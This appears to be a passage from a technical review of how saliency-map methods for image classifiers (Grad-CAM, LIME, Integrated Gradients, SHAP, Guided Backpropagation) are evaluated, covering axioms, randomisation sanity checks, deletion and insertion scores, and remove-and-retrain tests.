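The heatmaps marked faces and hairstyles, and the network often misclassified female doctors and male nurses. Selvaraju and colleagues then found that 78% of the doctors in the search results were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added pictures of female doctors and male nurses, kept the number per class the same, and retrained the network. Test accuracy rose to 90%, and in their examples the new heatmaps marked white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

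This is better evidence than the correlation with occlusion in one respect, because the heatmaps suggested a specific fault and correcting it had the expected effect. But the experiment had no control group. Someone looking only at the misclassified pictures might have noticed the same pattern, and counting the men and women in the training data would have revealed the bias directly. The improvement shows that the bias was real, but not how much Grad-CAM helped to find it.

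### LIME and Grad-CAM compared

Neither paper compared its method with the other, and the choice between them often depends on access. A company that offers a classifier over the internet usually returns only its outputs, which are enough for LIME but not for Grad-CAM. For someone with full access to a convolutional network and thousands of photographs to explain, Grad-CAM needs much less computation. The difference shrinks a little when explanations are needed for many classes, because each run of the network gives LIME the probabilities of all classes, while Grad-CAM needs a new backward pass for each class.

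| | LIME | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Class discrimination | A separate surrogate for each class | A separate set of weights for each class |
| Resolution | One superpixel; outlines follow edges in the photograph | One cell of a 14 × 14 grid on VGG-16; Guided Grad-CAM adds detail that hardly depends on the class |
| Faithfulness | Fits the network's outputs on altered photographs and can report how good the fit is | Uses slopes at the original photograph and reports no measure of fit; average correlation with occlusion of 0.254 |
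| Access needed | Inputs and outputs of any model | Feature maps and gradients of a convolutional network |
| Cost | 1,000 runs of the network by default | One forward pass, and part of a backward pass for each class |

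## 2017–2018: Axioms and randomised networks as tests of an explanation

Until 2016, researchers judged a heatmap by its looks, by whether it highlighted the object, or by how well it matched the effect of covering parts of the photograph. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argued that such tests can't show whether a method is faithful. If altering the highlighted pixels lowers the class score, those pixels may have been the network's evidence, or the network may just be reacting to an image unlike its training data. If a heatmap for a butterfly highlights the leaf underneath it, the method may have failed, or the network may really use the leaf to recognise the butterfly.

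They therefore started from axioms, properties that every attribution should have, and looked for a method that provably has them. A year later, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed replacing the network's weights with random numbers and checking whether the heatmap changes. This test needs neither altered photographs nor outlines of objects.

### The axioms of Integrated Gradients

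Sundararajan and colleagues score each feature relative to a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of evidence. For photographs they use a black image. One of their examples is a tiny network with two inputs, which could be the strength of the stripes $s$ and the strength of the muzzle $m$ in a photograph. Its "cat" score is

$$F(s, m) = \mathrm{ReLU}(s - 1 - m)$$

A photograph with $s = 3$ and $m = 1$ scores 1, and the baseline, with both at 0, scores 0.

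The sensitivity axiom requires a nonzero score for a feature if the input differs from the baseline in that feature alone and the output differs too. Guided Backpropagation breaks this axiom. With the stripes fixed at 3, raising the muzzle from 0 to 1 lowers the cat score from 2 to 1, but the muzzle's signal is negative, so Guided Backpropagation drops it and gives the muzzle a score of zero. The plain gradient breaks the axiom wherever the output has levelled off. The function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ its slope is 0, so the plain gradient gives $x$ a score of zero even though the output is higher than at $x = 0$.

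Implementation invariance says that two networks with the same output for every input must get the same attributions. The network $G(s, m) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(s - 1) - m)$ has the same output as $F$ when $s$ and $m$ are not negative. DeepLIFT, a method that replaces the slopes in the backward pass with differences from the baseline, gives 1.5 to stripes and −0.5 to muzzle for $F$, but 2 and −1 for $G$. Layer-wise relevance propagation also breaks this axiom. Grad-CAM does too, because it depends on the feature maps inside the network. *When Explanations Lie* cites work by Viering and colleagues, who could alter Grad-CAM's heatmaps arbitrarily with slight changes to a network's architecture.

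Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline, which is 1 in the example. The plain gradients, 1 and −1, add up to 0, and their products with the inputs, 3 and −1, add up to 2, so neither satisfies completeness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness gives the size and sign of each attribution a meaning. Without it, one can only compare attributions within a map.

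Integrated Gradients satisfies all three axioms. It fades the photograph in from black, computes the gradient at each stage, averages the slopes, and multiplies each average by how far the feature has moved from the baseline $x'$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the stages are $s = 3\alpha$ and $m = \alpha$, so the cat score is $\mathrm{ReLU}(2\alpha - 1)$. The score is flat for the first half of the path, and then its slopes are 1 for the stripes and −1 for the muzzle. The average slopes are therefore 0.5 and −0.5, and the attributions are 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5. They add up to 1, and they are the same for $G$. On real networks, Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradients are usually enough. By completeness, the attributions should roughly add up to the right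 total, and if they do not, the user should take smaller steps.

LIME uses only a model's outputs, so it satisfies implementation invariance. It does not guarantee sensitivity, because all its altered inputs might lie in a region where the output is flat.

### SHAP and its relation to LIME

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, asked which axioms LIME's surrogate should satisfy. The surrogate is a base value plus one score for each visible part of the input:

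$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

Local accuracy requires the surrogate to match the model's output exactly on the original input. LIME broke this rule in the earlier example with the cat's head and body, where the surrogate gave 1.1 and the model gave 0.9.

Missingness requires that a part absent from the original input get a score of zero. If a model uses fever and cough as inputs and the patient has no cough, the cough scores zero. All the methods Lundberg and Lee compared had this property, so it rules none of them out.

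Consistency means that a part's score must not fall if the model changes so that the part contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is visible. In the example, the model gave 0.9 if the head or the body was visible and 0.1 otherwise. Suppose a new version gives only 0.5 for the body alone. The head still adds 0.8 when nothing else is visible, and it now adds 0.4 to a visible body, where it used to add nothing, so the head's score must not fall.

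Only the Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among its players, satisfy all three axioms. A part's Shapley value is the change in the output when that part is revealed, averaged over every order in which the parts can be revealed one at a time. In the original model, whichever patch comes first adds 0.8 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.4. In the new version, the head gets the average of 0.8 and 0.4, which is 0.6, and the body gets 0.2.

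With many parts there are far too many orders to try. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's own procedure can find the Shapley values. Their Kernel SHAP hides random parts, runs the model and fits a linear surrogate by weighted least squares, as LIME does. It drops the limit on the number of parts in the explanation, and it replaces LIME's weight for each altered version with

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M - 1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M - |z'|)}$$

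where $M$ is the number of parts and $|z'|$ the number still visible. When all parts or none are visible, the denominator is zero and the weight infinite, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly in these two cases. With four patches, a version with one or three visible patches has a weight of 0.25 and a version with two has 0.125.

LIME's weights fall steadily as more of the photograph is hidden, but SHAP's are symmetric, so a version with only one superpixel visible counts as much as a version with only one hidden. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), the forerunner of the SHAP paper, already contrasted this symmetry with the "local" weights that earlier methods had chosen by rule of thumb. For a photograph with 100 superpixels, all the versions with exactly one visible together have about 25 times the weight in SHAP of all the versions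 with exactly 50 visible, whereas LIME's default samples mostly hide around half. SHAP thus settles how wide the vicinity should be, but it gives up the idea that nearby inputs should count more.

The axioms do not fix the other weakness in that example. If both patches are needed, or if each adds 0.4 independently, SHAP again gives each patch 0.4. Its base value is 0.1 in all three cases, so its explanations of the three models are identical, whereas LIME's at least had different intercepts. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that Integrated Gradients does not show interactions between features either.

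Lundberg and Lee asked online workers to divide credit among the inputs of simple models, to see whether they would do it the way SHAP does. One model gave a sickness score of 5 to a patient with fever or cough alone and 2 to a patient with both. For a patient with both, SHAP gives each symptom a credit of 1, the average of the 5 points it adds when counted first and the 3 it subtracts when counted second. The workers' answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME. Because the workers knew the models' rules, this supports the axioms as an account of fair credit, but it doesn't test whether SHAP is faithful to a deep network, whose rule nobody knows.

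The two sets of axioms can also lead to different answers. Suppose the output is the smaller of two numbers, which are both 0 at the baseline and 1 and 3 at the input. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the number that is 1, because it alone limits the output at every point on the path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values split the credit equally, because the output stays at 0 until both numbers have risen. Sundararajan and colleagues call choosing between these results "somewhat subjective". They give a proof that Integrated Gradients is the only method that follows a single path from baseline to input and always treats interchangeable features alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that this and later uniqueness proofs for the method all fix the class of attributions and the path in advance.

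No axiom in either set requires resolution. Treat the whole photograph as a single part, and the only possible explanation gives it the difference between the model's output and the base value. That explanation satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency perfectly, but it shows nothing. At the other extreme, Lundberg and Lee explained handwritten digits pixel by pixel, with 50,000 samples per explanation. The axioms hold equally well in both cases, so they give no reason to prefer the detailed map. (Proofs that some axioms conflict with each other came later.)

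### Heatmaps from randomised networks

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether an explanation depends on what the network has learned. An explanation of a trained network should look different from one of the same network with random weights, which has learned nothing. They randomised the weights in two ways. Cascading randomisation starts at the output layer and works downwards until no learned weights remain. Independent randomisation replaces the weights of one layer at a time and leaves the other layers unchanged.

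The largest network was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, which they randomised in 17 steps. They also used a small convolutional network and a small fully connected network, each trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on small images of clothes (Fashion MNIST).

They compared the heatmaps before and after randomisation by eye and with four measures. Two were rank correlations, one of the signed scores and one of their absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. The fourth compares the directions of edges. To calibrate the measures, they compared random maps with each other, which gave values close to 0.

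The plain gradient and Grad-CAM both changed when the weights were randomised. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same on all the networks, whichever layers were randomised. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM pass the test and the two guided methods fail.

Grad-CAM did not pass every comparison. On Inception v3, its SSIM values were as high as those of the two methods that failed. This is probably because SSIM was computed in windows only five pixels wide, and a heatmap enlarged from a coarse grid varies so little within such a window that any two score as similar. Whether Grad-CAM passes therefore depends on the other comparisons.

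For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on whether the signs of the values were kept. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network were randomised, and the rank correlation without signs stayed high. With signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the photograph remains visible even when the gradients are noise. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying images of digits by random numbers, which left the digits visible. They rightly concluded that looking at the maps can mislead, but this is a problem more with how Integrated Gradients is usually displayed than with the values themselves.

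In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained the small networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. The plain gradients changed substantially, and Grad-CAM's maps broke up into separate patches. The Guided Backpropagation images changed somewhat but still had positive scores across most of the digit, so a viewer could easily have mistaken them for a sensible explanation.

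These results matter most for Guided Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues had built to be both detailed and class-specific. No other method of 2016 seemed to be both. But Guided Grad-CAM's images were nearly the same for a trained and an untrained network, so their detail is no evidence about what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* gives a medical example with Guided Backpropagation, which supplies that detail. An Inception v4 network had learned to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Its Guided Backpropagation image was virtually indistinguishable from that of a network with random weights, and both showed crisp outlines of the bones.

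Adebayo and colleagues found that such images strikingly resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network or training data. The 2023 textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as "essentially edge detectors".

Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because a program that ignored the network and drew new random dots each time would pass with excellent scores. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used cascading randomisation on a newer kind of image classifier, found correlations below 0.5, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test can't support that conclusion, because it shows at most that the maps depend on the weights, and they could do so in a misleading way.

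### Why Guided Backpropagation redraws the photograph

Nie and colleagues had proved a similar result, also in 2018. They considered a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a layer that computes class scores, with all weights random. With enough filters, Guided Backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever class is chosen.

A patch of two pixels is enough to show how this works. Let the patch be (1, 0), a bright pixel next to a dark one, and let there be four filters: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each filter occurs twice, once with a weight of +1 for "cat" and once with −1. The first two filters respond to the patch with 1, so they are active. The other two respond with −1, and the ReLU switches them off. Going back to the pixels, each method adds up a different selection of filters:

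| Method | Filters it adds up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | All active filters, with both weights | (0, 0) |
| Deconvolution without pooling | All filters with weight +1, active or not | (0, 0) |
| Guided Backpropagation | Active filters with weight +1 | (2, 0) |

Guided Backpropagation returns the patch at twice its brightness because the two active filters have the patch in common. The plain gradient keeps both signs, so that common part cancels too. In a real random network the cancellation is imperfect and leaves noise. Swapping all the signs would turn the "cat" weights into those of another class, but Guided Backpropagation would still return (2, 0).

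Deconvolution lacks the step that excludes inactive filters, so on this network it produces only noise. Adding a pooling layer largely corrects this, because the largest response in each block usually comes from an active filter. Deconvolution then behaves much like Guided Backpropagation. But pooling sometimes selects the wrong responses, which may explain the odd textures in deconvolution images.

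The small size of the filters also matters, because it takes far fewer random filters to reproduce a small patch than a whole image. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, a convolutional network with 64 filters gave a clearer picture than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units, even though they had shrunk the image for the fully connected network. The sharpness of these pictures therefore comes partly from the architecture.

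The proof covers only random weights. For trained networks, Nie and colleagues offer an approximate argument and experiments on VGG-16. Guided Backpropagation reproduced every fine detail of a cat photograph when all the weights were random, but left out much of the background when they were trained. Nie and colleagues therefore call the recovery partial, and explain that trained filters do not respond to patches without edges or other patterns they have learned. Randomising only the fully connected layers made almost no difference to the image, although these layers combine the evidence into class scores. The Guided Backpropagation image also hardly changed when they altered a panda photograph imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby (a tall fur hat).

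So the image does contain some information about the trained network, namely which patches its convolutional layers let through. Zheng and colleagues build on this and read such maps as showing the input information that the network used in its decision. On this reading, the images may still be useful, but they do not show how much each pixel counted towards "tiger cat".

### Objections to the randomisation test

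Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, disputed the claim that Guided Backpropagation contains no information about the class. They compared VGG-16's maps for pairs of classes in photographs with several objects. The maps marked almost exactly the same pixels, but before scaling for display, their average values differed by up to 80% of the larger average. Scaling each map to its own maximum hides this difference.

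Gu and Tresp divided each map by its total, separately for each colour, because a difference in overall strength doesn't show where the evidence for a class is. They then subtracted one map from the other and kept the positive values. For photographs altered to fool the network, the new maps differed between the right class and the wrong one. Disturbing the pixels marked by these maps also restored the network's accuracy better than disturbing those marked by other methods. As with the subtraction that Zhang and colleagues used on deconvolution, the information became visible only after an extra step. This fits the earlier result that workers who saw images made without such a step named the right one of two classes only 44.44% of the time.

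Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of images. An MNIST image contains a digit on an empty background. A correct map of the trained network marks the digit, but a map of a random network may well mark it too, because there is nothing else to mark. The two maps can be similar even if the method is faithful. Most ImageNet photographs, with one object in the middle, have the same problem to a lesser degree. The task is a confounder because it determines both what the network learns and which images the testers use.

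They designed tasks in which a trained network should look somewhere that a random one would not:

- In one task, half the digits lacked their lower part, and the network had to recognise which ones.
- In another, a rectangle or a circle sometimes appeared next to the digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape, each with 99% accuracy.
- In the third, each image combined two ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label.

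On these tasks, the maps from both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation differed clearly from those of a random network. In the tasks with two objects, both methods marked the object that mattered. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient to Guided Backpropagation.

Their example images are enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model. They suggest that the method can reveal what a network ignores if it is conspicuous, but they don't show that the method is safe to use on ordinary photographs. Someone who has only the X-ray and its Guided Backpropagation image still can't tell whether the network has learned anything. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) also changed the task. It applied randomisation tests to networks that locate objects as well as name them, and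 reported that the explanations of one detector, EfficientDet-D0, passed.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticised ranking methods by the similarity values. They proved that, under mild conditions, pure noise achieves the lowest expected SSIM, so a noisy method such as the plain gradient scores well partly because it is noisy.

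They also showed that randomising the upper layers leaves much of a network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't use it, whatever their weights, and a faithful map should leave it dark both before and after randomisation. In ResNet-34, a residual network with shortcut connections, the class scores before and after randomising one layer were strongly correlated. A faithful explanation should then change only a little, so a method could score better on the test by being less faithful.

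Binder and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 photographs with blurred copies. In this test, Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation did substantially better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. Both methods do badly in randomisation tests. Several of the researchers had helped to invent layer-wise relevance propagation, so they had an interest in the outcome, but this doesn't affect their proof about noise. They advise using randomisation only to check whether the weights affect the explanation at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

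### From sanity checks to statistical tests

Explanations other than attributions can also look convincing for a random network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper describes a similar result for the language model BERT with completely random weights. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations could partly predict whether film reviews were positive or negative.

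The paper argues that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty and test it against a null hypothesis. For example, a researcher could test the claim that a heatmap method's brightest point lies on the right object in 75% of photographs. The researcher randomises the network $B$ times and computes this percentage each time. If no random network reaches 75%, the p-value is $1/(B+1)$. With $B = 20$ that is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

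This differs from the test of Adebayo and colleagues, which checks only whether the map changes. Random dots would pass their test because they change every time, but would fail this one because they would hit the object no more often with the trained network than with the random networks. On MNIST, where even a random network's map may mark the digit, this test would correctly show that marking the digit is not evidence of learning.

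Besides full randomisation, the paper suggests comparisons with shuffled labels, networks with a single random block, and partly trained networks, each of which tests a different claim. It calls correcting for such false positives "a low bar". The deeper problem, according to the paper, is that even an explanation that clearly beats every random network may be one of several incompatible explanations that fit the trained network equally well.

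## 2018–2026: Measuring faithfulness by removing parts of the image

A randomisation test can show that a heatmap ignores the network's weights, but a map that passes may still mark the wrong pixels. A more direct check is to remove the marked pixels and measure how much the class probability changes, as Samek and colleagues did in 2015. This has since become the usual way to compare heatmap methods. But a network needs a number for every pixel, so removing a pixel means replacing it with another value.

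### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) turned the idea into two scores in *RISE*. For the deletion score, they set pixels to a constant value a few at a time, starting with those highest in the heatmap, and record the class probability after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve. Lower is better, because the probability should fall early if the heatmap is faithful.

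Suppose a photograph consists of three equal parts: a cat's head, its body and the background. One heatmap ranks them in that order and another in the reverse order. The "tiger cat" probabilities might be:

| Order of removal | Nothing removed | One third | Two thirds | Everything | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, body, background | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| Background, body, head | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.63 |

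Straight lines connect the points, so the first area is the average of the three segments' midpoint values, 0.65, 0.3 and 0.15. The first heatmap is better.

Insertion starts from an image without content and adds the pixels back, starting with the highest-ranked. A larger area under the curve is better. If both tests fill the gaps in the same way, a map's insertion curve is the deletion curve for the reversed ranking, read backwards. The first heatmap would therefore score 0.63 on insertion and the second 0.37.

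For the insertion test, Petsiuk and colleagues started from a blurred copy of the photograph, because the network might classify an oval region on a plain canvas as a balloon. For the deletion test, they replaced the removed pixels with a constant value, because a good classifier can infer the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

They used both scores to compare Grad-CAM and LIME. They also tested their own method, RISE, which multiplies the photograph by thousands of random masks and averages the masks, weighted by the class probability each one produces. These are the results on ImageNet:

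| Method | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Insertion, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

LIME did slightly better than Grad-CAM in all four columns, though two of the differences are tiny. RISE did best in all four, which is not very surprising, since it measures importance by blacking out parts of the image, much as the deletion test does.

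The two scores also favour different kinds of map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion. It recommends deletion, on the ground that deletion starts from the real photograph and insertion from an artificial image. That is a good reason to trust the beginning of a deletion curve, but the curve ends at an empty image too. (The paper's own method did best on deletion.)

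### Average drop, average increase and a fake heatmap

Another pair of measures keeps what the heatmap marks and removes the rest. Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, introduced them to compare Grad-CAM with a variant of their own. They multiplied each pixel by its heatmap value, so that strongly marked regions stayed visible and unmarked ones went dark. Let $Y_i$ be the class probability for photograph $i$ and $O_i$ the probability for its masked version. Over $N$ photographs,

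$$\text{average drop} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_i \frac{\max(0,\, Y_i - O_i)}{Y_i}$$

A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 counts as a 50% drop. Average increase is the percentage of photographs for which the masked version gets a higher probability than the original, which can happen when the mask removes a distracting background. A good map should have a low average drop and a high average increase.

Neither measure penalises a map for marking too much. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, demonstrated this with Fake-CAM, a heatmap that is 1 everywhere except for a 0 in the top left corner. It says nothing about the network, and the masked photograph is almost identical to the original. They tested it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. The results for VGG-16, in per cent, were:

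| Method | Average drop (lower is better) | Average increase (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 | 11.12 | 19.56 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 20.10 | 8.82 | 36.60 |
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 | 32.87 | 35.70 |

Fake-CAM easily won on the first two measures. Its average increase was close to half, presumably because darkening the corner raises the probability about as often as it lowers it. Fake-CAM scored poorly on deletion but beat Grad-CAM on insertion.

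Grad-CAM's score in the insertion column is also odd, because it is about a third of the 0.615 that Petsiuk and colleagues had measured on the same network and dataset, although the two deletion scores agree closely. The insertion scores probably differ because the starting images did, which means that insertion scores from different papers are not comparable.

Fake-CAM also casts doubt on comparisons between real methods. Poppi and colleagues measured how much of the photograph each map highlights, which they call complexity, and found 15.65% for Grad-CAM and 26.33% for Grad-CAM++. Some of Grad-CAM++'s advantage in average drop may therefore come from showing the network more of the photograph.

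As a replacement they proposed ADCC, which combines average drop with complexity and coherency. Coherency is high if the method produces the same heatmap again when applied to the masked photograph. With all three on a scale from 0 to 1,

$$\text{ADCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{coherency}} + \frac{1}{1 - \text{complexity}} + \frac{1}{1 - \text{average drop}}\right)^{-1}$$

ADCC is a harmonic mean, which is close to zero if any of its components is. Fake-CAM highlights the whole photograph, so its ADCC was 0.01%, compared with 53.52% for Grad-CAM.

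In *Opti-CAM*, Zhang, Torres and colleagues (2023) proposed a different remedy called average gain, which measures how much the probability rises instead of how often. Fake-CAM often raises the probability, but only by a tiny amount, so its average gain should be close to zero.

### Retraining the network on images with holes

Sundararajan and colleagues had already raised the main objection to all these tests, which is that the probability may fall because a photograph with holes is unfamiliar, not because the network has lost evidence. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new ResNet-50 trained on photographs damaged in the same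 way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there and the original network could not use it.

Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore trains a new network after each removal:

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test photograph.
2. In each one, replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training photographs.
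4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test photographs. The lower it is, the better the heatmaps found the informative pixels.

Hooker and colleagues did this for 18 ways of computing a heatmap, using ImageNet and collections of bird and food photographs, and trained five networks on each altered collection. They included random rankings and an edge detector as controls. The table gives the percentage accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels.

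| Ranking | ImageNet | Birds | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Plain gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |

The three standard methods did worse than chance, except that Guided Backpropagation did slightly better than chance on all three collections with 10% removed. This exception appears in Hooker and colleagues' own figures, although they write that the three methods did worse at every level of removal. SmoothGrad-Squared, which adds noise to the photograph 15 times, squares the gradients and averages them, did far better than every other method in the table.

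The bad result is partly due to Hooker and colleagues ranking pixels by their signed values, which put pixels with strongly negative values last. When they squared the values first, all three methods did slightly better than chance, which is still poor for methods that have access to the network's weights.

The original ROAR experiments did not test Grad-CAM or LIME. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) later applied ROAR to Grad-CAM on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. Grad-CAM was among the best methods, whereas with Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were removed.

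### What retraining changes

ROAR solves the problem of unfamiliar images by testing a different network from the one the heatmaps explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. Stable accuracy is weaker evidence that the removed pixels were uninformative, because other pixels can carry the same information. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset.

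The wolf classifier illustrates the difference. Its faithful heatmaps mark the snow. If we remove the snow from the images and train a new classifier on them, it can learn to tell the animals apart by their muzzles. Its accuracy then stays high, so the faithful heatmaps score badly on ROAR.

The new classifier might recognise wolves without using their muzzles, because every wolf would now stand on a large patch of uniform colour that alone would identify the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, showed that the shape of the removed regions often reveals the class in this way. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the pattern of holes. When one attribution method chose the holes, the network's accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs.

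This probably helps to explain how a heatmap can do worse than chance. Holes along the edges of a bird show its outline, which random holes would not. The edge detector also did worse than chance.

### Filling the holes

Rong and colleagues wanted to make the holes hard to recognise. They replace each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, in which the four direct neighbours count twice as much as the diagonal ones:

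$$x = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of diagonal neighbours})$$

Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the equations depend on each other, so a program solves them together. Adding a little random noise then keeps a network from recognising the filled pixels by their exact relation to their neighbours.

The tests used CIFAR-10 and eight methods: Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and three noise-averaged versions of each. One test compared how the methods ranked when the most important pixels were removed first and when the least important were removed first. Another compared the rankings with and without retraining. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same ranking.

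| Rankings compared | Average colour | Neighbour filling |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When the removed pixels were filled with the average colour, the ranking of methods depended on the order of removal. With the better filling, different orders gave mostly the same ranking, and retraining hardly changed it. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining and called the result ROAD (remove and debias). This cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. It also meant that ROAD tests the original network, which the heatmaps are meant to explain.

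Tests can agree and still be wrong, however, and the eight methods were variations on only two. ROAD also partly reversed ROAR's ranking. In ROAR on ImageNet, the squared version of Integrated Gradients had done far better than the version with ordinary averaging, but in ROAD on CIFAR-10, ordinary averaging came first of four versions and the squared version third.

### A preference for blurry maps

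Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring a heatmap, or similar processing done without using the network, often improves a method's ROAR score, even though it cannot add information about the network. On three image datasets, blurrier maps consistently scored better, and the same pattern appeared in ROAD.

This is probably because neighbouring pixels are so similar. In CIFAR-10, the correlation between direct neighbours is 0.89. Using a detailed map to choose which pixels to remove can take out thousands of scattered ones, but those left in between still show roughly what was there. A blurry map leads to the removal of whole regions, leaving no nearby pixels to show what they contained.

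This matters for Grad-CAM, whose maps are always smooth. In the 2021 experiment on CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM scored slightly better than a more detailed method, but the two scored about equally after the researchers smoothed the detailed maps. ROAR and ROAD therefore cannot fairly compare a coarse map with a detailed one, because the detailed map could identify the right pixels and still score lower.

### Filling and choice of class in breast MRI

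In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) examined how much such choices change the result in a medical setting. They trained a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and exchanges information between them through attention, to classify breast MRI scans as "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". They used 1,022 scans, 116 of them for testing, and the network was right 57% of the time.

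They removed patches in steps of 5% and filled the gaps in four ways: with an extremely dark value, an extremely bright value, the lowest value in the scan, or nothing at all. The last option, attention masking, excludes a patch from the network's calculations, so it needs no filling. These are the deletion scores for some of the methods, where lower is better:

| Method | Dark | Lowest value | Bright | Attention masking |
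|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout combines the attention from all layers with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM. The most important effect of the filling was on how far the methods were from chance. With the dark filling, no method was clearly better than a random order, and HiResCAM looked slightly worse. With attention masking, all three were much better. A researcher who had tried only the dark filling could have concluded that the heatmaps were useless. Poolpol and colleagues stress that the filling also changed which of the top two methods came first, but those differences are well within the margin of error.

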